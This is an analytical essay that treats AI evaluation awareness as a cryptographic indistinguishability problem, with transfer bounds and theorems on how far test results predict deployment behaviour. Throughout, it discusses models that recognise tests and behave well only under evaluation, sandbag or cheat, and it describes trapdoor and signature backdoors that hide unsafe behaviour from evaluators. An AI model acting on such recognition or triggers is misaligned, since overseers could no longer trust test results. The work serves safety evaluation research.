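# Making AI evaluations indistinguishable from deployment as a pseudorandomness problem

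## Evaluation awareness as a distinguishing problem

Evaluation awareness is an AI model's ability to tell whether someone is testing it or using it in deployment. Developers rely largely on pre-release tests to decide whether to release a model and with which safeguards. In these tests, the developer or an outside auditor sets up a fictional situation, such as a user asking for help with a fraud or a company giving the model access to a mailbox, and a grader counts how often the model does the wrong thing. In deployment, the user and the mailbox are real, so misbehavior causes real harm. A model that can tell tests from deployment could behave well in tests and badly in deployment, and the count would then mislead anyone who relied on it. Cryptography precisely defines when an observer cannot tell two sources apart. Applying that definition to AI testing replaces the vague goal of "realistic"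 tests with the specific question of whether anyone can produce test inputs that a given model cannot distinguish from real ones.

Safety tests are run to forecast how a model will behave in deployment. Most evaluations leave this forecast implicit, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026) makes it explicit. It measures how often an unreleased model misbehaves on simulated traffic, treats that rate as a prediction, and checks it against real traffic after release. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) states the underlying assumption that behaviour under evaluation approximates behaviour in deployment, and notes that the two settings can differ in prompts, context, incentives and how closely the model is watched.

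Some of those differences are ordinary sampling problems. A test set with too many hard questions gives a skewed rate, and a better mix of questions fixes it. A model recognising that it is being tested is a worse problem, because running more of the same tests does not help. Suppose a model assists with fraud in none of 10,000 test conversations. If it recognised them as tests and behaved accordingly, another 10,000 will only give a more precise estimate of how it behaves when it recognises a test. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among the notable developments since January 2025 that models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real deployment, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

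### Recognising, saying and acting

The evidence suggests that we should distinguish between whether a model can recognise a test, whether it says that it has recognised one, and whether it acts on that recognition. People often treat them as the same.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) uses "evaluation awareness" only for the capability to distinguish evaluation from deployment, and treats the propensity to wonder about the question and act on the answer as separate. The capability harms a test's validity only when the model also has the propensity. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) likewise says the problem arises if models "recognise and act on" being in an evaluation.

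The easiest sign of evaluation awareness to observe is a remark such as "This appears to be a test," which occasionally appears in the chain of thought that many current models write before they answer. Counting these remarks gives only a lower bound on recognition, so their absence is poor evidence that a model is unaware. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) applied a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's internal activations, to six openly downloadable models. In every model, at some layer, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real user prompts better than chance. Yet a judge model found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of what each model wrote. Across prompts, the rank correlation between the probe's signal and the judge's stayed below 0.19 at every layer of every model. The benchmark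 prompts also differed from the user prompts in topic, style and length, which may explain some of the probe's success.

To see acting on its own, it helps to take recognition out of the picture by simply telling the model. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values bias their answers, did this in a betting task, with a note at the head of each prompt that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. The measured bias fell in almost all the models. (Such a note may also work as a hint to be careful, so the size of the effect is hard to carry over to models that have to work it out for themselves.)

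Recognizing an evaluation can make a model look either better or worse than it would in deployment. Li and colleagues list several possible effects. A model may behave better because somebody is watching, or worse because nothing in a simulation has consequences. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose, or cheat by exploiting what it knows about the exercise. Evaluators can't apply a standard correction when they don't know the direction of the error.

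A model's remarks about being tested can also be a poor guide to how it acts. Feng and colleagues found the neurons in one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, whose activity differed most between remarks about being tested and the rest of the reasoning. When they held those neurons at their usual level, the remarks nearly vanished and the model refused fewer harmful requests. The loss of the remarks accounted for only 4–10% of the drop in refusals. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures of awareness and its effects across 37 open models, and found that only one of 15 correlations between the measures was significant.

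### The distinguishing game

Cryptography defines the recognition part of the problem with a game. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024), a paper on watermarks and attacks on classifiers, describes this game between a sender and a distinguisher. When the model is the distinguisher, the game runs as follows.

1. The sender tosses a fair coin out of the model's sight. On heads the sender draws an input from the supply of tests, on tails from real use.
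2. The model receives that one input without a label. "Input" here means everything the model would have in front of it: instructions, messages, files, the results of any tools.
3. The model guesses "test" or "real".

A distinguisher is any procedure that can play this game. A language model can, and so can a keyword search or a bored intern.

The score is called the advantage. Take the probability that the distinguisher says "test" on a test input, subtract the probability that it says "test" on a real one, and drop the minus sign if there is one:

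advantage = | Pr(says "test" on a test) − Pr(says "test" on a real input) |

Suppose a model labels 70% of tests and 40% of real inputs as "test". Its advantage is the absolute difference between these rates, 0.30. A model that labels every input "test" catches all the tests but has an advantage of zero, because its answers carry no information. The difference is an absolute value because a model that is reliably wrong can still distinguish tests from real inputs and has only swapped the labels.

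The literature uses two measures of advantage that are easy to confuse, because one is twice the other. If a fair coin decides whether each input is a test or real, the 70/40 model is right on 70% of tests and 60% of real inputs, or 65% of rounds, which is 15 points better than guessing. Głuch and colleagues call that 0.15 the advantage, and *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) likewise counts an accuracy of 0.60 as an advantage of 0.10. Goldwasser's *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography* instead writes the definition as a difference of two probabilities, which is 0.30 for this model. This form is more convenient for comparing rates of behaviour.

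Advantage is also different from confidence. The fair coin is a convention, and tests and real inputs need not be equally common in practice. If one input in a thousand is a test, the 70/40 model will say "test" about 400 times per thousand inputs and be right less than once on average. A model that wanted to avoid false alarms would have little reason to act on that guess. But a small advantage can still be dangerous. Suppose a model recognises 5% of real inputs with certainty, because they contain something no test ever contains, and cannot distinguish the rest from tests. Its advantage is only 0.05, but it could misbehave on that 5% without any risk that a test would catch it.

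### Indistinguishable to whom?

An advantage belongs to one distinguisher. A guarantee has to cover many, so cryptographers first name a distinguisher class, a set of procedures usually limited in size or running time. Two sources are computationally indistinguishable for that class if no member of it has more than a stated small advantage. Głuch and colleagues use the class of all circuits up to a given size. Goldwasser's version is asymptotic: for sources X and Y that produce strings of length k, every efficient algorithm A and every constant c,

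| Pr(A says 1 on a string from X) − Pr(A says 1 on a string from Y) | < 1/kᶜ

once k is large enough. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some polynomial in k. So the advantage has to shrink faster than 1/k, than 1/k², and so on for every power. Goldwasser notes that one could limit a different resource, such as memory, and keep the rest of the definition.

A source is pseudorandom if an efficient procedure produces it and no distinguisher in the class can separate it from the true distribution. In the classic case, the true distribution is a sequence of fair coin flips, and the procedure stretches a short random seed into a much longer string.

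In the simpler case where two distributions are statistically identical, each input has the same probability under both, so every distinguisher has zero advantage, however much computing power it has. Nearly identical distributions are almost as hard to tell apart. Goldwasser's example is a source that matches fair coin flips except that the all-zeros string comes up half as often, and the all-ones string 1.5 times as often, as it should. For long strings, no one with a reasonable number of samples will notice the difference.

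A pseudorandom distribution can be far from uniform and still look random to an observer with limited computing power. Take a generator that stretches 100 random bits into 200. It can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so its output distribution is almost as far from uniform as possible. An observer with unlimited time could list every string the generator can make and use the list to tell the two distributions apart with an advantage within 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of 1. An observer with ordinary resources might do no better than guessing. Nobody has proved that efficient generators of this kind exist. One-way functions are functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and Goldwasser reports a theorem that they exist if and only if there are pairs of efficiently produced distributions that are far apart but that no efficient observer can distinguish. Most cryptographers believe one-way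 functions exist, and modern encryption depends on them.

AI tests will never be statistically identical to real use. If a test uses an invented company, for example, the company has no customers, and somebody with enough time could find that out. The most we can hope for is computational indistinguishability, in which the differences exist but the model cannot find them. Goldreich (2012), in *Pseudorandom Generators*, observes that pseudorandomness is "subjective to the observer" rather than an inherent property of an object. The same test suite can therefore be indistinguishable from deployment for this year's model but not for next year's.

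Goldwasser points out that the property belongs to distributions, not single strings, since either source could have produced any one string. Reviewers who ask whether a particular prompt looks realistic are therefore not asking quite the right question. Each prompt in a suite might look realistic while the suite as a whole is recognizable as a test, for instance because the same six fictional employers keep appearing.

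### How well the definition fits AI testing

| Cryptography | AI testing |
|---|---|
| True distribution | The inputs a model will receive in deployment |
| Generator | The test generator: the people and programs that produce evaluation inputs, including simulated users and tool responses |
| Distinguisher | The model under test |
| Distinguisher class | The models, and the ways of running them, that a guarantee should cover |
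| Security parameter | No clear counterpart |

One difficulty with the top row is that nobody can write down the distribution of deployment exactly, as a cryptographer can for fair coin flips. Before release, the candidate model has no deployment at all, so the best available stand-in is a sample of an earlier model's traffic. Williams and colleagues had about 1.3 million conversations, a large sample for the field, but these came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data for model improvement. The sample also excluded business customers, API use, and every conversation with a file attached. Tests that match the sample perfectly would therefore match only that slice of past use. The UK AISI case study raises a further problem, which it calls task-driven awareness. Many of the risks that testers care about arise only in high-stakes tasks for which probably nobody yet uses the models.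 Even a perfect imitation of the surroundings does not help if the task itself hardly occurs outside tests.

The lack of a security parameter, shown in the bottom row, is a bigger gap than it looks. The security parameter is the k in Goldwasser's inequality, in practice often the length of a key. If computers get faster, the designer can lengthen the key, which increases the attacker's work far more quickly than the user's. Test designers can spend more effort on realism, but they have no formula for how much that effort lowers the model's advantage. Even in cryptography, the asymptotic definition allows a break at any particular length, and Goldwasser says that such definitions need adapting before they apply directly to practice. For AI tests, a useful statement would have to give an upper bound on a particular model's advantage on particular inputs.

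Cryptographic definitions cover every efficient adversary, including algorithms nobody has thought of, whereas an evaluator faces one trained model. This makes the evaluator's task easier in one respect, because the tests have to fool only that model, and only the part of it that governs its behaviour. A difference between evaluation and deployment is harmless if nothing the model does depends on it. This idea underlies the transfer bound, an inequality that limits how far the rate of bad behaviour can differ between evaluation and deployment.

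In another respect it makes the evaluator's task harder, because the evaluator cannot inspect the model's best strategy and can only try to elicit it by asking questions. Li and colleagues found that questions chosen because they worked well on one model could leave another near chance. A low measured advantage may therefore mean that the model cannot tell evaluation from deployment, that the evaluator asked the wrong questions, or that the model could tell but did not answer honestly.

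### The model's game and the evaluator's game

The same literature contains a second distinguishing game that is easy to confuse with the one above. In the model's game, the model has to distinguish test inputs from real ones. In the evaluator's game, the evaluator has to distinguish a safe model from an unsafe one by its behavior. The mathematics is the same, but the evaluator wants indistinguishability only in the model's game.

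*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) describes evaluation as a game in which a tester sends N inputs, drawn from a fixed evaluation distribution, to a system that is either clean or tampered with, and guesses which it is from the answers. Let ε be the statistical distance between the clean and the tampered system's answers, averaged over the evaluation inputs. Then no test has an advantage above N × ε. If ε is 0.001 and N is 100, the advantage is at most 0.10. If ε is exactly zero, the advantage is zero for every N, however capable the tester, because the answers carry no information about which system produced them.

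The two games are connected because the ε in that bound depends only on behaviour on evaluation inputs. A model that wins the model's game well enough can answer every test as a safe model would. This makes ε zero, so the evaluator loses no matter how many tests it runs.

The reverse does not hold, because an evaluator can miss an unsafe model even when no model can recognise the tests. Głuch and colleagues describe 2022 work by Goldwasser and others on undetectable backdoors, which uses digital signatures to plant hidden behaviour in a classifier so that no observer with limited computing power can tell the altered version from the original. The hidden behaviour appears only when an input carries a secret mark. An evaluator could draw test inputs from real traffic, so that the model had no way to recognise them, and still never include an input with the mark.

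## Proofs about what indistinguishable tests would guarantee

If no procedure in a large enough class can tell test inputs from real ones, then a model in that class misbehaves about as often in deployment as it does in tests. The proof takes only a few lines. Judging how much protection this gives is harder, because the two rates can differ by an error term, and for rare and severe harms that term can be larger than any rate a developer would tolerate.

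### The transfer bound

A model and a grader can be combined into one program. The model answers an input, and the grader outputs 1 if the answer is bad and 0 if it is fine. If we read a 1 as the guess "test", the combined program can play the distinguishing game, so it counts as a distinguisher even though nobody would build a test detector this way.

On test inputs, the machine outputs 1 exactly as often as the grader flags the model's behaviour in evaluation. Call that rate p_test. On real inputs it outputs 1 at the rate of flagged behaviour in deployment, p_real. So the machine's advantage is

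advantage of (model + grader) = | p_test − p_real |

The right-hand side is the behaviour gap. Now suppose that the distinguisher class contains this machine, and that no member of the class has an advantage above α. Then

p_real ≤ p_test + α

This is the transfer bound. It also works in the other direction, so p_real cannot be far below p_test either. The bound holds for every grader that fits within the class, so a single guarantee covers fraud, flattery, sabotage and anything else that a program can recognise with reasonably little computation, including behaviour that nobody has thought to count.

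If the class contained only this machine, the bound would be circular, because claiming a small advantage would be the same as claiming a small behaviour gap, which is what the evaluator wanted to find out. The bound becomes useful when the evaluator has other grounds for believing the advantage is small, such as a proof about the test generator. Whether any generator can keep the advantage small against a strong model is a separate question.

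The class also has to be big enough. Głuch and colleagues state their guarantee for all circuits up to some size S, and point out that any machine-learning pipeline can compile into a circuit. For the transfer bound, S must be at least the size of the model's circuit plus the grader's. A guarantee against small detectors would not cover a large model. (Their advantage is half of the one used here, so it needs doubling before it goes into the bound.)

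The grader must work the same way in evaluation and deployment, using only the input and the answer. Evaluators often know more, such as which message in a simulated mailbox is the bait, so they can catch things that a grader of real traffic would miss.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, proves a version of the bound that uses mutual information instead of advantage. Let R be the regime, either evaluation or deployment, and let Z be everything the model observes. The mutual information I(Z; R) measures how much Z reveals about R. If every action has a loss between 0 and B, the expected losses in evaluation and deployment differ by at most

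B × √(2 × I(Z; R))

In the proof, the model learns about the regime only through Z, so its actions cannot carry more information about the regime than Z does. By a standard inequality, if the actions carry little information about the regime, their distributions in evaluation and deployment must be close.

This version is hard to use for AI tests because it counts all the information in Z, even what a model couldn't extract. Suppose every test names an invented company, and someone with unlimited time could discover that the company doesn't exist. If evaluation and deployment are equally likely, I(Z; R) is at its maximum of about 0.69 (in natural units), and the bound is 1.18 × B, which is more than the largest possible loss. A bound for a limited distinguisher class can still be small, because it counts only the differences that distinguishers in the class can detect.

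The bound can also fail because Santos-Grueiro lets the same action have different losses in evaluation and deployment. For example, a model might run the same destructive command in a sandbox, where it does no damage, and on a real server, where it does. The difference in loss is large even though the behaviour is identical. The bound is therefore safe to use for how often a model does something, but not for how much harm results. Santos-Grueiro also warns that the theorem is not a safety guarantee.

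### Sufficient but not necessary

A small advantage guarantees a small behaviour gap, but a model can have a small gap even when its advantage is large. Suppose a model always distinguishes tests from deployment, but helps with fraud in 0.1% of cases in both. Its advantage is 1 and its behaviour gap is zero. The transfer bound still holds for this model, but is useless because it only guarantees a gap of at most 1.

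The online post *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this case "awareness-robust consistency". Nayan and colleagues likewise allow for models that internally encode the difference between evaluation and deployment without changing their behaviour, though only experiments can show how often real models do this. Developers might find it easier to train a model to ignore signs of testing than to remove them all, but good behaviour in tests would not show that the training had worked. The model might be behaving consistently, or it might still be treating tests differently, and the test results would look the same.

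A test that fools the model can also fail to predict how it will behave in deployment. The same post describes a hypothetical test in which a model designs a company's security systems and believes the job is real. The developer then deploys the model as a member of a security team, where it works badly with colleagues. The transfer bound never applied, because the test inputs did not resemble the inputs of that deployment. To use the bound, evaluators need test inputs that match the deployment they want to predict, both in content and in frequency, which is a stronger requirement than looking real.

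### The bound in numbers

Suppose evaluators run 3,000 independent tests and the grader flags none of them. If the true failure rate in tests were 0.1%, the probability of seeing no flags would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So the evaluators can say with 95% confidence that the test failure rate is below about 0.1%.

What they can say about deployment depends on the advantage:

| Largest advantage in the class | Bound on the deployment failure rate | Failures per million interactions |
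|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.11% | 1,100 |
| 0.5% | 0.6% | 6,000 |
| 5% | 5.1% | 51,000 |
| 50% | 50.1% | 501,000 |

With an advantage of 0.5%, a service that handles a million interactions a day could have up to 6,000 failures a day, though the true number might be zero. With an advantage of 0.5 (50%), in the bottom row, the bound is useless because it allows the model to fail in half of all interactions. An advantage that large is not unusual, since a detector has it if it is right three times out of four when tests and real inputs are equally common.

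Running more tests barely lowers the ceiling on failures once the advantage is the larger term. Ten times as many clean tests would bring the test failure rate below 0.01%, but with an advantage of 0.5%, the ceiling would drop only from 6,000 failures a day to 5,100.

The transfer bound adds the advantage to the test failure rate, so it cannot guarantee a deployment failure rate below the advantage, however good the test results are. A rate of 0.6% may be acceptable for rude answers. For an action that could kill people, a developer might tolerate only one case in ten million, so the advantage would also have to be below one in ten million. A detector with that advantage would be right 50.000005% of the time.

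A multiplicative guarantee would be much better for this purpose. If no input is more than twice as likely in deployment as in tests, then any given kind of failure is also at most twice as likely in deployment. A failure rate of 0.1% in tests would mean at most 0.2% in deployment, and one in ten million would mean at most two in ten million. Computational indistinguishability does not provide this guarantee. It allows some inputs to be impossible in tests and possible in deployment, provided they are rare in total or no distinguisher in the class can detect them.

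### Repeated looks

All of this is about a model that sees one input. A model that sees several inputs from the same source can pool the evidence. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a single-author preprint from February, includes a proof of the standard limit on how fast the evidence adds up. Let τ be the statistical distance between a test input and a real one, meaning the largest advantage that any distinguisher could have if computing power were no object. Over m independent inputs, the statistical distance is at most

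1 − (1 − τ)ᵐ

If τ is 1% and m is 100, this comes to 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

This holds because the definition of statistical distance lets us draw a test input and a real input together so that they differ with probability τ. If we draw m such pairs independently, the two sequences are identical with probability (1 − τ)ᵐ, and in that case nobody can tell which is which.

Whether the distance gets that high depends on what the 1% consists of. If 1% of real inputs contain something that no test contains, the distance for 100 inputs reaches the full 63%, because one such input is enough to identify deployment. If instead some harmless feature appears in 51% of real inputs and 50% of tests, the distance for one input is also 1%, but the distance for 100 inputs is only about 8%.

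Evaluators therefore have to be careful about what they count as one input. In a long task, a model may read a hundred files and tool results. If evaluators measured the advantage one file at a time, they cannot use that number as the advantage in a bound on what the model does over the whole task. Even the formula for independent inputs may be too optimistic, because two files can each look real and still contradict each other in a way that real files would not.

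Memory matters for the same reason, since it lets a model combine evidence across tasks. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) uses game theory to study what happens without memory. In its game, a principal decides whether to deploy an AI agent that may be aligned or misaligned. The agent chooses between a good action and a bad one. If deployed, a misaligned agent gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the agent isn't deployed, both players get zero. Before deciding, the principal runs tests that simulate the agent's choice.

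If the agent knows which rounds are tests, both types behave well in them, so the tests don't distinguish between the types. But an agent that remembers nothing of earlier rounds and cannot tell a test from the real task has to choose the good action with the same probability every time. If that probability is 90%, the agent has only a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests in a row.

Chen and colleagues prove that with enough tests the principal can screen out misaligned agents almost perfectly. For some payoffs, a principal who commits to a deployment rule in advance can do even better by deploying misaligned agents that have a strong enough reason to behave. In exchange for deployment, such an agent will accept a share of good behaviour of at most R/(R + 1), which is 50% when R is 1 and 99% when R is 99. If the principal commits to a rule, screening still works when the agent gets noisy hints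 about its position in the sequence.

This goes further than the transfer bound, which compares two rates without explaining them. In the game, not knowing whether it is being tested gives a misaligned agent a reason to reveal itself in tests and to behave better in deployment. Chen and colleagues assume, as a worst case, that this agent would rather not be deployed than always take the good action. If it preferred deployment even on those terms, the principal could get it to behave perfectly. A more convenient assumption is that every test offers the same choice as the real task, so the tests leave out no real situation.

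### Regions absent from tests

The transfer bound applies to the average over all inputs, so it is weaker for any one kind of input. Suppose medical questions make up a share w of both the tests and real use. Consider a distinguisher that outputs "test" only when the input is a medical question and the grader flags the answer. Its advantage is w times the behaviour gap on medical questions, so that gap can be as large as α/w. If α is 0.5% and w is 1%, the model's failure rate on medical questions could be up to 50 percentage points higher in deployment than in tests.

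The problem is worse for inputs that the tests do not contain. Suppose that 0.01% of real use consists of situations that no test covers, and that the tests match the rest perfectly. No distinguisher has an advantage above 0.01%, which is a far better match than anyone could reasonably hope for. Yet the model might fail in every one of those situations, causing 100 failures per million interactions that the tests could not have caught. The transfer bound still holds, since it allows for an extra 0.01% of failures. But a low average failure rate is not very reassuring if the missing situations are also the ones with the highest stakes.

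This can happen without the model recognising anything. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car whose tests included hardly any snow. Snow may be rare across all trips, but a customer in a snowy region will encounter it on nearly every trip.

*On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives a toy example that works the same way. An agent has to cross a grid without stepping on lava. Blue guardrails line the safe bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in deployment. An agent can pass the tests equally well by learning to follow the guardrails or by learning to avoid lava, but one that follows the guardrails may step on lava when they are missing.

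Santos-Grueiro turns this into a theorem. Suppose the tests cover a finite set of situations, and two models behave identically in all of them but differently elsewhere. Then no test restricted to those situations can tell the two models apart, even with repetition. This follows almost immediately from the assumptions, one of which is that such a pair of models exists. The theorem does not show that a particular model has a hidden fault. It applies equally whether a model depends on test cues by accident or uses them strategically, because the tests cannot distinguish the two.

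A safety test's reliability therefore depends more on whether the model can recognise some real use as real than on whether it can recognise tests.

### How wrong an evaluator can be

The transfer bound limits the behaviour gap when tests are hard to distinguish from deployment. Srivastava asks the opposite question: if the tests do differ from deployment, how large an error is unavoidable? The setting has a safe model and an unsafe one that behave identically except on a set of inputs called triggers. A trigger does not have to be a secret code. Snow would count. The symbols are:

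- ε, an upper limit on the share of triggers among test inputs
- δ, a lower limit on the share of triggers among real inputs
- L, the difference in average loss between triggers and other inputs, where losses run from 0 to 1
- m, the number of independent tests

A passive evaluator draws m test inputs at random, looks at the model's answers, and estimates its average loss in deployment. For at least one of the two models, the expected error of that estimate is at least

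(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

If δ = 0.1, L = 1, ε = 0.0001 and m = 1,000, triggers make up a tenth of real use but only one in 10,000 tests. The bound is then 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023, so no analysis of the 1,000 tests can keep the expected error below that for both models.

The proof compares the two models' answers in tests. A single test can reveal a difference only if it hits a trigger, which happens with probability at most ε. The statistical distance between the two sets of m answers is therefore at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵐ, by the formula for repeated looks. The models' true losses in deployment differ by at least δL, so an estimate closer to the wrong model's loss is off by at least δL/2. When the answers don't help tell the models apart, the evaluator picks the wrong one at least half the time. Multiplying the two factors of 1/2 gives the 1/4 in the error bound.

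The factor of one quarter makes the theorem's bound understate the evaluator's unavoidable error. In the worked case, suppose the safe model's loss is 0 and the unsafe model's is 0.1. If a trigger turns up, the evaluator knows that the model is unsafe. If none does, the best compromise is to estimate a loss of about 0.048, which gives an expected error of about 0.048 for either model. The true limit is therefore roughly twice the theorem's lower bound.

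More tests solve this problem. With 50,000 tests instead of 1,000, the bound falls below 0.0002. Testing on real inputs would solve it with fewer tests, because a tenth of them are triggers. Srivastava assumes that the evaluator has no access to real inputs. This is true of many test suites, but not of methods that reuse past conversations, such as the one from Williams and colleagues.

Srivastava also calculates how many tests it takes to hit a trigger. If a share ε of test inputs are triggers, it takes 1/ε tests on average to hit one, and the probability of missing every trigger in m tests is (1 − ε)ᵐ. For ε = 0.001, 2,996 tests are enough for a 95% chance of hitting at least one, and 4,606 for a 99% chance. Srivastava writes that detection "requires" these numbers, but the proof shows only that they are enough (2,995 would also be enough for 95%). This is the same calculation as in the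 example of 3,000 clean tests. In both, a test is useful only if the grader recognises the failure when it happens.

Human testers do not usually draw their tests blindly. They follow up on odd answers. An adaptive evaluator, who chooses each test after seeing the earlier results, might seem to escape the limit. In Srivastava's adaptive theorem, a random hash function assigns every input a number between 0 and 1, and the inputs with numbers below ε are the triggers. Earlier answers contain no information about untried inputs, so each new input has a probability of ε of being a trigger, however the evaluator chooses it. For an evaluator with m tests, the worst-case expected error is at least

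(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With the same ε, L and m as before, this is about 0.00002, a thousand times smaller than the passive bound, because the formula no longer contains δ. A set scattered at random over all inputs is expected to make up the same share of deployment inputs as of test inputs, so there is hardly any hidden risk for the evaluator to miss, as Srivastava acknowledges. The theorem shows that follow-up questions do not help against triggers with no pattern, but it does not show that a large deployment risk can escape an adaptive evaluator. Most realistic failures do have a pattern, which a tester can use to find more of them. For example, a tester who sees a car skid on a wet road will think of trying snow.

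The preprint also contains errors that affect some results more than others. One theorem concerns evaluators who use a probe on the model's internals to detect whether an input is a trigger. Let γ be the probe's accuracy on triggers plus its accuracy on other inputs, minus 1. Srivastava claims that 18/(γ²e²) × ln(12/η) samples are enough to estimate the deployment loss to within e, with probability at least 1 − η.

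The formulas that correct for the probe's mistakes are wrong. Suppose the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, 10% of real inputs are triggers, and the loss is 1 on triggers and 0 elsewhere. The true average loss is 0.1, but the formulas converge on 0.012 as the evaluator collects more samples. An evaluator who can score real interactions could average the scores without a probe. An extension of the adaptive theorem also contradicts itself, because its bound is zero in the case where Srivastava claims it agrees with the original. The passive bound does not depend on the formulas or the extension, and each step of its proof is short and standard.

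### The trapdoor theorem

Enough tests will overcome the passive bound. In the remaining theorem, Srivastava claims that in some cases no feasible number of tests would be enough. The theorem uses a trapdoor one-way function, which is infeasible to reverse without a secret called the trapdoor. Nobody has proved that these functions, or any other one-way functions, exist.

Srivastava makes these assumptions about who can do what:

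- The model computes a particular trapdoor function f internally, and behaves unsafely only when the two halves of an input match under f.
- The deployment environment holds the trapdoor, so it can reverse f and make every real input match.
- The evaluator can send inputs to the model and read its answers. The evaluator does not have the trapdoor and cannot compute f.

If each half of an input is n bits long, a random test input matches with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which is practically never. Every real input matches, so δ = 1. The claimed conclusion is that any evaluator limited to polynomial time can correctly guess whether the model is safe with probability at most 1/2 plus a negligible amount. The model would therefore look safe in every feasible test despite behaving unsafely on every real input.

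The argument depends entirely on the assumption that the evaluator cannot compute f. An evaluator who could compute f would choose one half of an input, compute the other half, and trigger the unsafe behaviour with the first test. Srivastava states that the separation between evaluation and deployment then fails.

It is unusual to assume that the evaluator cannot compute f. Cryptographers normally let the attacker compute a one-way function and require only that it be hard to reverse. Srivastava's definition does the same, but the description of the evaluator contradicts it. The result therefore depends on keeping f secret rather than on f being hard to reverse. If secrecy is possible, the trapdoor adds little, because a long random password shared by the model and the deployment environment would produce the same separation without any unproved cryptographic assumption.

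Whether the secrecy is realistic depends on the evaluator. A developer testing its own model has the weights that the model uses to compute f. An outside auditor who can only send queries is closer to the evaluator the theorem describes. The signature-based backdoors that Głuch and colleagues describe do not need this secrecy, because someone who knows how to check a digital signature still cannot forge one.

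The proof also has a gap. Srivastava rules out three ways of finding a matching input (reversing f, computing f forwards, and guessing at random), but a complete proof would have to rule out every possible method, and there is at least one more. A one-way function only has to be hard to reverse on typical inputs, so it may map the all-zeros string to itself. An evaluator who tries all zeros in both halves then finds a match immediately. A more careful choice of function would avoid this, but the argument as written does not work for every function it allows.

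Even with that repaired, the theorem would cover only testing before release by an evaluator who never sees a real input. Every input in a sample of real traffic would match, so any competent monitoring would notice the unsafe behaviour on the first day. The theorem also requires someone with the trapdoor to prepare every real input. That is hidden cooperation between a model and whoever supplies its inputs, a different problem from a model that has learned to notice tests. Srivastava similarly cautions that all the bounds concern worst-case models built for the proofs and do not imply that models trained in the usual way behave like this.

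## Theory on whether a test generator can fool a stronger model

The transfer bound is only useful if somebody can produce tests that the model, and everything else in its distinguisher class, cannot distinguish from real use. Complexity theorists have proved that such tests exist for any class of bounded size, but producing them takes more computation as the distinguishers grow and the required accuracy rises. They have not proved a comparable result for a generator with less computing power than the model it has to fool. Cryptographers can build such generators for random bits by relying on hard mathematical problems, but realistic conversations and computer environments don't obviously contain any.

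### Two kinds of pseudorandom generator

A cryptographic generator uses less computing power than the distinguishers it has to fool. A laptop can run the generator in milliseconds, and the output should still look random to an attacker with a data centre. The attacker may know the whole program and run it on as many seeds as they like. The output is safe because the seed is secret and too long to guess, and because recovering the seed from the output would require inverting a one-way function.

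A Nisan-Wigderson generator can use more computing power than its distinguishers. Theorists use it to remove randomness from algorithms. An algorithm that needs a thousand coin flips can run on the generator's output instead, once for each possible seed, and return the majority answer. The algorithm is the distinguisher in this case. It has a fixed running time and isn't an adversary, so the generator can safely take longer to run than the algorithm does.

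The University of Waterloo notes *Lecture 11 Hardness vs Randomness* describe how to build such a generator from a function f that is hard on average, meaning that circuits up to a certain size can barely beat guessing its value on a random input. The generator applies f to many selections of bits from the seed, chosen so that any two selections overlap only a little, and outputs the results. A circuit that could tell these results from random bits could also predict one of them from the earlier ones, and so would compute f more accurately than its hardness allows for a circuit of that size. The generator needs more power than the distinguishers because it has to compute f itself.

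| | Nisan-Wigderson | Cryptographic |
|---|---|---|
| Who has more computing power | The generator | The distinguisher |
| Unproved assumption | A function that is hard on average for the distinguishers | A one-way function |
| What protects the output | Distinguishers cannot compute the function | Distinguishers do not know the seed |
| Position in AI testing | Evaluators have more resources than the model | The model has more resources than its evaluators |

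A Nisan-Wigderson generator is enough for testing as long as the evaluators have more resources than the model. They can have more even when the model is strong, because a team can spend weeks on a scenario that the model sees for a few minutes, and a program can call a language model a thousand times to write and revise a single test. Such a program uses much more total computation than the model it tests. But computation is only a rough measure of skill. If a model notices flaws that its evaluators would not have found with any amount of effort, the evaluators need a cryptographic generator.

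### Why cryptographic hardness does not carry over

A proof of security for a cryptographic generator shows that anyone who can tell its output from coin flips can also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is hard, such as factoring large integers. A similar proof for simulated customer emails would have to show the same about anyone who can tell them from real emails, and it is hard to see why that would be true. A postcode in the wrong city, or a customer who explains the problem too clearly, might give away a simulated email. Noticing these things takes knowledge of the world and doesn't require reversing a one-way function. No known hardness assumption seems to cover this case.

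A general method that works for every target distribution is impossible. Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan (2009), in *Regularity, Boosting, and Efficiently Simulating Every High-Entropy Distribution*, consider a target function that gives a yes or no answer for every n-bit input, and a simulator that tries to imitate those answers. They prove that for every size s of at least n, there is a target that defeats every simulator of size s. For each simulator, some distinguisher larger than s by only a factor polynomial in n can tell its answers from the real ones with an advantage of at least 0.45. (They state this as a gap of 0.9 in correlation, which is twice the advantage.)

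The target in this proof is a randomly chosen hash function, and the distinguisher computes the function and checks the answer. Real conversations may be easier to imitate because they are not random hash functions, but that would need a proof.

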